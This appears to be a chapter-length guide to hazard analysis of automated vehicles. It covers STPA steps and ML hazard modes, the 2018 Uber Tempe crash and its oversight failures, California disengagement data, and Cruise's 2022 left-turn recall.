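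Some entries need a number before engineers can use them. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, with half a second before the brakes take effect and a gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the robotaxi needs

11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 26 metres

to stop. To finish 10 metres short of the bus, the software must give the command at least 36 metres away. If the red lights come on when the car is already closer than that, it cannot stop gently in time. This gives the designers a reason to make it slow down earlier, when the bus shows its amber warning lights.

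One possibility can produce several entries. Braking too weakly also leads to H-1, and keeping the brakes on long after the bus has left could lead to H-3 if a fire engine is waiting behind. The analyst then repeats the analysis for the other controllers. For example, a remote assistant might tell the software to go round the bus while the bus's lights are flashing, or the regulator might leave a permit unchanged after repeated reports of illegal passes.

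Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories provably cover every way a command can go wrong. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which it could go wrong, and one who never imagines a motorcycle behind the robotaxi will leave UCA-2 out of the table. An existing safeguard is not a reason to omit an entry, since it may fail.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, a valve could stick after the software correctly commands the brakes, or an assistant's instruction to wait could arrive late over a congested network. An FMEA of the hardware will supply many of these scenarios.

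For the first case, Leveson and Thomas list four general causes. The controller may break down physically, its rules for choosing commands may be wrong, another controller may give it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may not match reality. A mismatched process model often accounts for accidents in which nothing has broken. The analyst's scenario has to explain why the model was wrong, because knowing only that the software had recorded the bus as parked doesn't show what to repair.

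In one scenario for UCA-4, the robotaxi stops correctly behind the bus. The bus's new LED lamps flicker too fast for people to see, but the camera often records them as dark. After detecting no flash for three seconds, the software reclassifies the bus as a parked vehicle and requests permission from remote assistance to go round it. The assistant sees no flashing lights in the video and agrees. The robotaxi pulls out as a child steps from in front of the bus.

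The four layers help the analyst find the latent conditions behind this scenario. In the design layer, a rule lets the software treat the bus as parked after three seconds, although it could wait until the bus folds away its stop sign or drives off. In maintenance, nobody at the company collected new training images after the school district started replacing its lamps a year ago. In testing, engineers ended every school bus trial as soon as the car had stopped, so they never checked that it would stay stopped. In oversight, the company's procedures set assistants a target of answering within 15 seconds but do not include an instruction to look for the stop sign.

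The assistant was supposed to be an independent check on the software, but both relied on the same camera. Like the two detectors in the fault tree, they had a shared cause of failure, so hiring more assistants would not help. A separate sensor might help, as might a rule that no one may send a robotaxi round a school bus until the bus has driven away. The rule would cause delays, since some buses really are parked.

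Each scenario should lead to a requirement, a test or both. Here the company could require the software to keep the vehicle stopped until the bus moves or folds its sign, and test this with every type of lamp used in the district. The record links the new test to UCA-4, H-1 and L-1, so that an engineer who later wants to shorten the wait can see what the wait protects against.

Beginners often get stuck at this step because four broad causes still leave them to work out much of the detail themselves. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal process that gives scenarios a fixed structure, much like the wording of unsafe control actions, so that reviewers can look for gaps.

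### Adapting STPA to machine learning

STPA treats software as one more controller, so it can accommodate a neural network fairly easily. It is harder for the analyst to describe that controller in a useful way. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the method on three AI systems, none of them a vehicle, and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first system uses linear regression to warn doctors in the Netherlands of sepsis in premature babies. The second, under development in Canada, adjusts insulin doses through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The third generates images from text for artists who are planning videos.

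The lead author gathered information from developers and users, carried out all three analyses and checked the results against published work and expert opinion. The four steps remained, with some changes. Developers told the researchers that they had little insight into or control over what a model had learned, but that they did control the data, the tests and how people used the output. PHASE therefore draws its boundaries around activities such as collecting data and developing the model. For the robotaxi, this would add a second control structure, in which a data team directs the people who label images of buses and receives reports of their errors.

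PHASE also allows a component's role to change. The sepsis software was meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the software is effectively in control. Similarly, a remote assistant with 15 seconds to answer and a "go round" button already highlighted may approve the software's decision without really making their own. Testing the software alone would miss these changes in role. Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis model could pass an accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusts it too much or misreads an alarm.

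Rismani and colleagues present one class of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use make a system change faster than its safeguards do. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas already lists control rules that become inadequate over time, so this class is less new than they suggest. Still, PHASE makes the problem harder to overlook, which is useful when a fleet's software changes every few weeks. The three cases show that a careful analyst can apply the method to AI, but the study did not measure whether it finds more hazards than another method would. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest having several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

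Other adaptations of STPA are more technical. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend the control loops to cover a model's development from its data onwards, and also examine what individual layers of a neural network do. They demonstrate their version, DeepSTPA, on automatic emergency braking. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets each step for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses language models to support the analysis.

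An analyst also needs to know which outputs to worry about. Colin Smith, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai proposed four "hazard contribution modes", which Gupta (2020) summarises in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. The modes differ in whether the output was accurate and whether the component behaved as it had during training and validation. Analysts use FMEA mainly to find errors, but two of the four modes involve accurate outputs.

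For example, a car may use lane markings to find its position. If some are missing, it may detect another set and keep exactly the right distance from them, but in the wrong lane. The output is accurate and of the usual kind, but the car is in danger. In the school bus case, the software might correctly measure a wide gap beside the bus and drive through it. Expected errors are more familiar. A detector that missed flashing lights in 2 per cent of validation images may also miss them on the road, and analysts need to determine whether the car can tolerate that.

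Accurate but unexpected behaviour is the oddest of the four modes. Gupta gives the example of two aircraft meeting head-on in uncontrolled airspace, where convention requires both to turn right. A learned system may have found that turning left usually avoids obstacles, but here it could collide with a pilot who follows the convention. The last mode, an unexpected error, might occur when an advertisement covering the side of a bus causes a detection error. Developers can reduce the expected modes with better data and validation. The unexpected ones require protection while the vehicle is running, such as a monitor that detects strange behaviour and a safe way to disengage the component.

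### The openpilot experiment

The output of STPA can guide testing as well as design. In an early attempt, *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) used it to decide when to feed false sensor data to an early version of openpilot, Comma.ai's driver assistance software. The software kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. All of the driving took place in a simulator.

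The researchers defined three hazards: getting too close to the car in front, stopping for no reason, and leaving the lane. They then built a table of circumstances from two quantities, the relative speed of the cars and the headway time, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. For example, accelerating is hazardous when the headway time is under about two to three seconds and the following car is faster. The fault began when the simulated car entered circumstances like these in the guided tests, and at a random moment in the comparison tests.

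Each approach had 5,640 runs, spread over five driving situations.

| Result | Guided by STPA | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the fault took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs that ended in a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards as a share of faults that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards as a share of all runs | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards with no alert to the driver | 402 (30.5%) | 877 (53.7%) |

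Rubaiyat and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the guided approach does better. It did worse as a share of all runs because the chosen circumstances never arose in about a third of the guided runs, so the fault stayed dormant. Guided faults also lasted only as long as those circumstances, whereas random faults continued to the end of the run and had more time to cause trouble. The experiment suggests that STPA can identify moments when a fault is especially dangerous, but it does not establish that guided testing finds more hazards for the same effort. The researchers called for larger experiments.

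The more practical result is that almost a third of the hazards in the guided runs came with no alert, so a driver who relied on the alerts would have been unprepared for them. The alerts that did appear came on average 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the situation, which is longer than the 1.8 seconds the researchers took as a typical reaction time. If camera or radar data disappeared completely, openpilot warned the driver and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first.

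The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Openpilot's own vision software was not open-source, so the researchers substituted a simple lane detector. Simulated rain caused a hazard in 93 per cent of the guided runs in which it took effect, and fog in none, but those figures apply only to the substitute detector.

### Recent work on trains

Some of the clearest recent uses of STPA in transport are on the railways. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, a master's thesis at MIT (Suzuki, 2025), applied the method to plans for semi-automatic operation on the Tokaido Shinkansen, a major high-speed line in Japan. Under these plans, automation will control the train between stations and a driver will remain in the cab. Suzuki found loss scenarios that could occur without any component failing, and recommended changes while they would still be fairly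 cheap to make. These included new functions to monitor subsystems, different interfaces for giving instructions and stronger software logic. The thesis is a good example of the method in use, but it is not an independent test because Thomas supervised it.

*Towards Applying STPA to Autonomous Railway Systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025) focuses on the second step and presents a control structure for trains with the same degree of automation. Neither project depends on learned software. Such software becomes more important when a railway removes the driver, because something else must then watch the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes Siemens's effort to assure the safety of AI functions such as obstacle detection on a driverless regional train.

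The unsafe control actions for such a train look much like those for the robotaxi, with a person on the track in place of the school bus, but the stopping distances are very different. A train travelling at 120 km/h and slowing by 1 metre per second squared needs about 556 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. Its obstacle detector must therefore recognise a person more than half a kilometre away. If the detector works perfectly at 200 metres but no further, the command to brake will still come too late.

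Large projects must also maintain the links between hazards and requirements as the design changes. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), a study of automatic train operation led by Hitachi Rail, was on its seventh revision in December 2025. That revision added an annex tracing functions to requirements and hazards, after reviewers had commented on the earlier text. An engineer who changes a function can use such a record to look up which hazards to re-examine.

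## Examining oversight: regulators, companies and human supervisors

In the school bus example, the control structure placed a regulator, a company and a team of remote assistants above the driving software. Oversight fails if none of them notices a danger, or if whoever notices it cannot act in time. An analyst asks what each could see, what each could stop, and how long stopping it would have taken. These questions are easiest to follow in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, because investigators obtained the car's sensor data, video of the person supervising it and the company's records.

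### The Tempe crash, second by second

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

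| Seconds before impact | Software's label and prediction for Herzberg | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
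| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software detects an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| About 1 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel; the car is doing 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, and the system reported no faults. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and predicted her path from what objects of the new type usually do. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

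Uber had also restricted braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited one second without alerting the operator. After that it braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

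A rough calculation shows how much the one-second wait mattered. If braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at the permitted rate, the car would have lost

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or about 8 mph. It would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of change to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 27 mph. The wait made things worse, but the software had already lost more than four seconds to its changing labels.

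The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and that the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are a best case because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber later resolved the conflict between the systems, changing its radar frequency and running both together.

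### The regulator

At this level, the analyst should ask for the rules in force on the day, the company's application, the regulator's questions about it, and any conditions or suspensions. A file that contains only the company's assurances is weak evidence of oversight. Correspondence showing that the regulator asked for more information is a good sign. Pennsylvania, for example, required all six companies that applied under its 2018 guidance to supply further documents or explanations before it granted a permit.

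Arizona had no such file for Uber. Companies did not have to apply to the state to test an automated car with an operator inside. Those testing empty cars had to declare in writing that they met some basic conditions, but the state's transport department had no process for checking the declarations. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, by which time the company had stopped. The state could intervene, but it had no routine source of information that might have led it to do so earlier.

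Federal oversight was also limited. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019 it had received 16 assessments, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. Disabling the Volvo's emergency braking did not violate any federal standard because none required that equipment.

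Compulsory reports are not always informative. California requires companies to report how often their automated systems disengage during tests, but the NTSB noted the criticism that a company can improve this figure by letting its software keep driving in riskier situations. The analyst should therefore find out what the regulator did with the numbers it received.

Regulators' powers have grown, but they apply at different stages. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. It can investigate defects, demand information and order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance, though it relaxed some of these requirements in 2025. States control access to their roads, so a company may need a permit in one state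 and face few requirements in another.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on approval in advance. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving and hold a named company responsible for how it drives. The government can demand safety information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. Ministers planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so an analyst looking at a British trial in 2026 should check which parts applied.

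European Union rules from 2022 require a manufacturer seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to show the approval authority that it has a safety management system, and to report on safety once the vehicles are in service. National traffic law still affects where the vehicles may run. Because such rules change often, the analyst should use the version that applied on the date of the accident and avoid judging a regulator by powers it gained later.

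### The company's safety management

Most companies can produce a safety policy, so the analyst should ask for evidence that people followed it. Useful documents include the safety manager's job description and reporting line, records of routine checks, and the risk assessment behind each decision to remove a safeguard.

At the time of the crash, Uber's testing group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The company had a drug-testing policy, but nobody had tested the Tempe operator before or during her employment, or after the crash. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had impaired her, but it treated the missing tests as evidence of how the company applied its own rules.

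Supervision of the operators had the same weakness. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and managers said they occasionally checked the recordings. They kept a record only when they found a violation, so the company could not show how often they had looked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy through these checks. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers knew that some operators used their phones, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

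Checking would have taken little effort. On the final trip the operator spent 34 per cent of the time when the car was moving looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. If a manager had viewed ten moments picked at random from a trip like that, the chance of seeing her look down at least once would have been

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

One downward glance would have proved nothing, because operators also had to use a tablet, but several would have given the manager a reason to watch more.

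Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried one person to watch the road and another in the passenger seat to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet for logging and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made logging easier. But the remaining operator had more to do than before, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind them to watch the road.

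When a company removes a person or a device, the analyst should look for a list of everything that person or device did, including useful things nobody had written down. "The tablet replaces the second operator" is a weak answer because it covers only the operator's logging. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, limited speeds to 25 mph and made its safety team independent of development.

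### The people supervising the vehicle

The analyst compares the time human supervisors have to act with the time they need. The time available runs from when a hazard becomes visible, or an alert sounds, to the last moment when action would work. The time needed includes noticing the hazard, deciding what to do, taking control and waiting for the vehicle to respond. Evidence can include gaze recordings, alert logs, rosters and trials in which supervisors face unexpected hazards.

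An attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had enough time to prevent the crash. Four days afterwards, police re-enacted the scene at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the driver could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber's safety arrangements therefore depended on the operator noticing an emergency without any prompt.

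The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and on an earlier pass along the same road she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, and the course prepared operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Company rules banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel.

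The NTSB linked the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. This is a problem for developers because people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

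"The operator must pay attention at all times" is therefore a weak answer. A stronger answer would explain how the company measures attention and what it does when attention lapses. After the crash, Uber fitted cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

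Remote assistants may be attentive and still have too much to do. Suppose one assistant covers 15 robotaxis, each of which asks for help 1.5 times an hour, and each request takes two minutes. The work fills

15 × 1.5 × 2 = 45 minutes of every hour.

If requests arrive at random, the assistant will already be busy for about three in four of them. An average response time could hide this, so the analyst should ask how long the longest waits were and what the vehicles did during them. Bad weather or a power cut could make many vehicles request help at once.

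### Probable cause and the criminal cases

The NTSB's board found, by a 3–0 vote, that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone (Insurance Journal, 2019). It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

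Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticizes the board for naming the operator's lapse as the probable cause despite accepting the evidence that people watching automation soon lose vigilance. This objection finds some support in the board's own wording, which described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. If such lapses are typical, a company that relies on operators to avoid them has made a predictable mistake.

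The board had reasons for its order. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, she had a clear view, and she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe had she been watching the road. She also knowingly broke a rule by streaming a programme, which is more serious than letting her attention drift. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* describes the operator's failure as the "immediate cause", which is a clearer term for what the board found.

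The order is still unfortunate, because many readers will remember only the probable cause. The recommendations better show where the board thought changes were needed. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. Three of the six sought to make developers monitor operators' attention or plan for lapses in it. An analyst can avoid the ordering problem by listing the immediate cause and the latent conditions together, without ranking them.

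The courts dealt only with the operator. In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it had been negligent. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for outputs of an AI system that they did not create and may not understand. The term only partly fits this case, because the operator was also at fault for something within her control.

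### Responsibility gaps

In hazard analysis, a responsibility gap is a hazard that no one had a clear duty to control. Philosophers usually use the term for harm that nobody is morally responsible for because nobody had enough control or foresight. By pairing gaps with hazards, Cummings gives investigators something practical to look for. In Tempe, for example, supervisors could review video after a trip, but nobody was assigned to check during the trip that the operator was watching the road.

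Ryan and colleagues, at the University of York, offer a way to find gaps before an accident. Their basic statement is "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, action or omission. Following *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and Morgan, 2025), they separate four kinds of responsibility: role (the duties of a job), causal (what brought the harm about), legal (liability) and moral (praise or blame). An AI system can have a role and cause harm, but it cannot be liable or blameworthy.

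The analysts list the people, organisations and AI systems involved, their tasks, and the resources they produce or use, such as a warning or a dataset. They draw lines showing who does what and who depends on it. They then test each task with a set of guidewords, which the table applies to the NTSB's findings. Ryan and colleagues label the collision warning "late" in their own model of the crash, but the other matches in the table are illustrations.

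| Guideword | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody monitored the operator's attention during trips |
| Insufficient | Managers seldom reviewed the videos |
| Misassigned | The head of operations managed safety without experience in it |
| Overloaded | One operator watched the road and logged events |
| Conflict | Two systems could send commands to the brakes |
| Late | The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
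| Incorrect | The software labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle |

The diagram also shows how a failure in one role makes another role harder. Poor risk assessment left the software with little ability to anticipate people crossing mid-block, so the warning came late and the operator had to make up for both. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew how the accident had happened. Public documents rarely named individuals within Uber, so the researchers' model treats the company as a single actor. A company's own analysts could fill in the names and would probably find more gaps as a result.

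Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the usual problem is too much responsibility rather than a gap. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with the driver, and the parents may fairly ask him to account for it. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

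Many people who develop, test, regulate or use an automated vehicle meet both conditions. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility. Holding everyone to account is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for people in suitable positions to take responsibility voluntarily, so that others can fairly hold them to account.

Some philosophers would reply that answerability without fault is not real moral responsibility, or that a gap in blame remains. An analyst does not need to settle this, because Kiener asks who must answer for a harm after it happens, while a responsibility gap in hazard analysis concerns who had the job of preventing it. Uber's engineers, managers and operator could all have been answerable for Herzberg's death even though none of them had the task of monitoring the operator's attention during a trip. Kiener's argument is most useful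 for deciding whom to interview, because it gives the analyst a reason to interview more than the person nearest the accident.

### Giving each finding an owner

Even when everyone shares an obligation to prevent accidents, each finding needs one owner, a named person with the authority and budget to correct it. "The engineering team" is a weak entry because every member can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. The table shows how an analyst might have assigned four findings from Tempe, using example job titles.

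| Finding | Owner | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitored operators' attention during trips | Head of operational safety | Alert logs and supervisors' responses from every shift |
| The car's own emergency braking was off | Head of vehicle engineering | Track tests with both braking systems active |
| The software discarded an object's history when its label changed | Head of prediction software | Tests with people crossing away from crosswalks |
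| No outside body reviewed the test plan | Senior official at the state transport department | A working application process with qualified reviewers |

The finding's owner should not have a target that conflicts with the repair. For example, a manager whose performance depends on the number of cars on the road is a poor choice to decide whether each car needs a second operator. Someone other than the owner should check the evidence before the finding is closed. Each entry also needs a deadline and a measure, such as a lower speed limit, to reduce the risk until the repair is ready.

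Some owners will be outside the company. The company cannot order a state to create an application process, for example, but it can appoint someone to raise the problem with the state and hire independent reviewers in the meantime. If the outside body declines to act, the company must decide whether to continue testing without that safeguard.

People who notice a hazard often cannot fix it. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose overlapping legal responsibilities, including a duty to point out a problem without a duty to solve it. They warn that their approach may discourage innovation and leave some gaps open. A company can separate these duties more easily. An operator who sees a colleague using a phone has to report it, the head of operational safety has to act on the report, and the record shows when each did so.

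## Examining design: perception, prediction, planning and the human interface

In Tempe, Uber's software worked as its engineers had programmed it. It discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, and it waited a second before braking hard. Someone could have questioned both design decisions before the car went on the road. An analyst examining design looks for such decisions in the driving software and in the equipment and rules around it.

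### Finding the stage that went wrong

The table gives a characteristic failure for each stage of the driving software, and a comparison that can reveal it.

| Stage | Characteristic failure | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misses an object, reports a phantom one, or gets its label or position wrong | Object list and raw sensor recordings |
| Localisation | Places the vehicle in the wrong lane or street | Estimated position and surveyed position |
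| Prediction | Forecasts the wrong path for another road user | Forecast path and the path taken |
| Planning | Chooses an unsafe path or speed although the forecast was right | Chosen plan and the available alternatives |
| Control | Follows the plan inaccurately | Planned path and the path driven |

Perception software usually gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers choose how high the score must be before the car reacts. A lower threshold means the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for more phantom objects, such as shadows. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in two Tesla models, Cummings reported in IEEE Spectrum. She also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to suffer rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human drivers. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, which dealt with unexpected braking, Cruise also identified the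 danger of a close-following vehicle hitting a robotaxi from behind. The analyst needs the rates of both missed and phantom objects at the threshold in use, because a company can improve either one by making the other worse.

Planning failures are easier to overlook because all the inputs are correct. For example, a robotaxi might detect a cyclist and correctly forecast that she will keep going at 20 km/h, but still pull out with half a second to spare because its rule for how large a gap to leave is faulty.

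If the company kept the recordings, its engineers can replay them in simulation with one stage's output corrected. If the car drives safely when given the true list of objects, the fault was probably in perception. If it still pulls out, they correct the forecast next, and then look at the planner. The result is sometimes ambiguous, because a more cautious planner might have left enough room for the perception error.

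### What disengagement reports show

California's annual disengagement reports describe each time during testing that an automated driving system stopped driving or a person took over. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted 8,216 reports from 2022 and 6,562 from 2023 by the stage that seemed to be at fault.

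| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Both years, known causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Planning | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| Perception | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| System hardware and software | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Localisation | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Causes outside the system | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Planning's share of the reports fell from 30 to 9 per cent in a year, which is too large a drop for better planning software alone to explain. Apple filed 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023, so the way it words its reports strongly affects the totals. Based on the shares that Khan and colleagues give for each company, Apple filed roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports. Without Apple's reports, prediction's share would drop from 24 per cent to about 2 per cent.

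The descriptions also lack detail. The 14,778 reports contain only about 540 distinct ones, because companies reuse stock phrases. Human drivers started 86 per cent of the disengagements, some purely as a precaution. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the driver's intervention and leaves out cases that would have ended harmlessly. The shares therefore reflect what companies wrote about their tests and are a poor guide to what causes crashes.

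Khan and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. One covered 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and attributed 35 per cent to planning, 26 per cent to hardware and software, and 21 per cent to perception. It had no separate category for prediction. The other examined more than 2,500 reports from 2021 and attributed 69 per cent to functional insufficiencies and 14 per cent to faults. This ratio of about five to one is more useful to an analyst than the ranking of stages, because it suggests that a search for faults alone would miss most of the problems.

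A company with thousands of its own reports may want to use a language model to sort them. In Khan and colleagues' best results, a large model agreed with the human reviewers on 95 per cent of the 2023 reports but only 78 per cent of the distinct descriptions. The higher figure counts the same stock phrases many times, so a person should still check any unusual report.

### The Cruise left turn of June 2022

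On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi was making an unprotected left turn, one with no green arrow to stop oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right-turning cars, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the Prius would turn right into the robotaxi's path, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the robotaxi stopped in front of the Prius. The Prius instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear.

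Cruise defended its software in its recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which covered the software on 80 vehicles. The company argued that the software faced two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. It added that this had happened only once in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, and that police considered the other vehicle most at fault. Cruise called the notice voluntary, but its longer filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), records that NHTSA suggested it.

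Cummings called the hard braking the worst possible decision, because the Prius was going too fast to turn. A rough calculation supports her on the speed. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, a turn with an assumed radius of 15 metres requires a sideways acceleration of

17.9² ÷ 15 ≈ 21 metres per second squared,

about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The Prius could have turned only after slowing to about 27 mph, which would have taken some 12 metres of hard braking. Whether the forecast was reasonable therefore depends on how far the Prius was from the corner and whether it was slowing down. Cruise gave neither detail in the notice.

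Cruise's argument about the two risks can also be written out. Let p be the probability that the Prius turns, F the harm from a front-end collision if the robotaxi keeps going, and R the harm if it stops and the Prius goes straight on. Braking is the better choice when

p × F > (1 − p) × R.

If a front-end collision is three times as harmful, braking is better whenever p is above 0.25. Braking could therefore have been right even if the software predicted that the Prius would probably go straight.

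But this justifies the decision only at the moment of braking, and only if there were no other options. The car could have waited before starting the turn, or perhaps taken a different path through it. Cruise determined that its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The main finding is a prediction error, but there was also a planning error, because the plan left the car badly exposed if the prediction was wrong.

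The figure of one in 123,560 is less reassuring than it looks, because few of those turns would have involved a speeding car in the wrong lane. The relevant rate is the share of such encounters that ended in a crash, and Cruise may have had only a handful of them. The police view of fault doesn't settle whether the design was adequate either, since a car in a city has to cope with speeding drivers. While it worked on a repair, Cruise sensibly stopped its fleet making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where the cars could drive. It gradually brought the turns back after the update on 6 July.

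### Independent monitors and fallback behaviour

A safety monitor is a separate component that checks the main software's plan and can override it. The reflexive planner had a similar purpose, but by Cruise's account it braked because of the shared forecast that the Prius would turn, so it could not correct an error in that forecast. To check a monitor's independence, the analyst can list its inputs beside those of the main software and mark every sensor, map, model and forecast they have in common.

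One kind of monitor takes distances directly from the lidar, without using labels or forecasts, and brakes if anything solid lies within the car's stopping distance. Such a monitor might have prevented the March 2023 collision with the articulated bus, because the lidar had measured the bus correctly. Because it can only brake, it would have been little use in the left turn, where the robotaxi needed to get out of the way.

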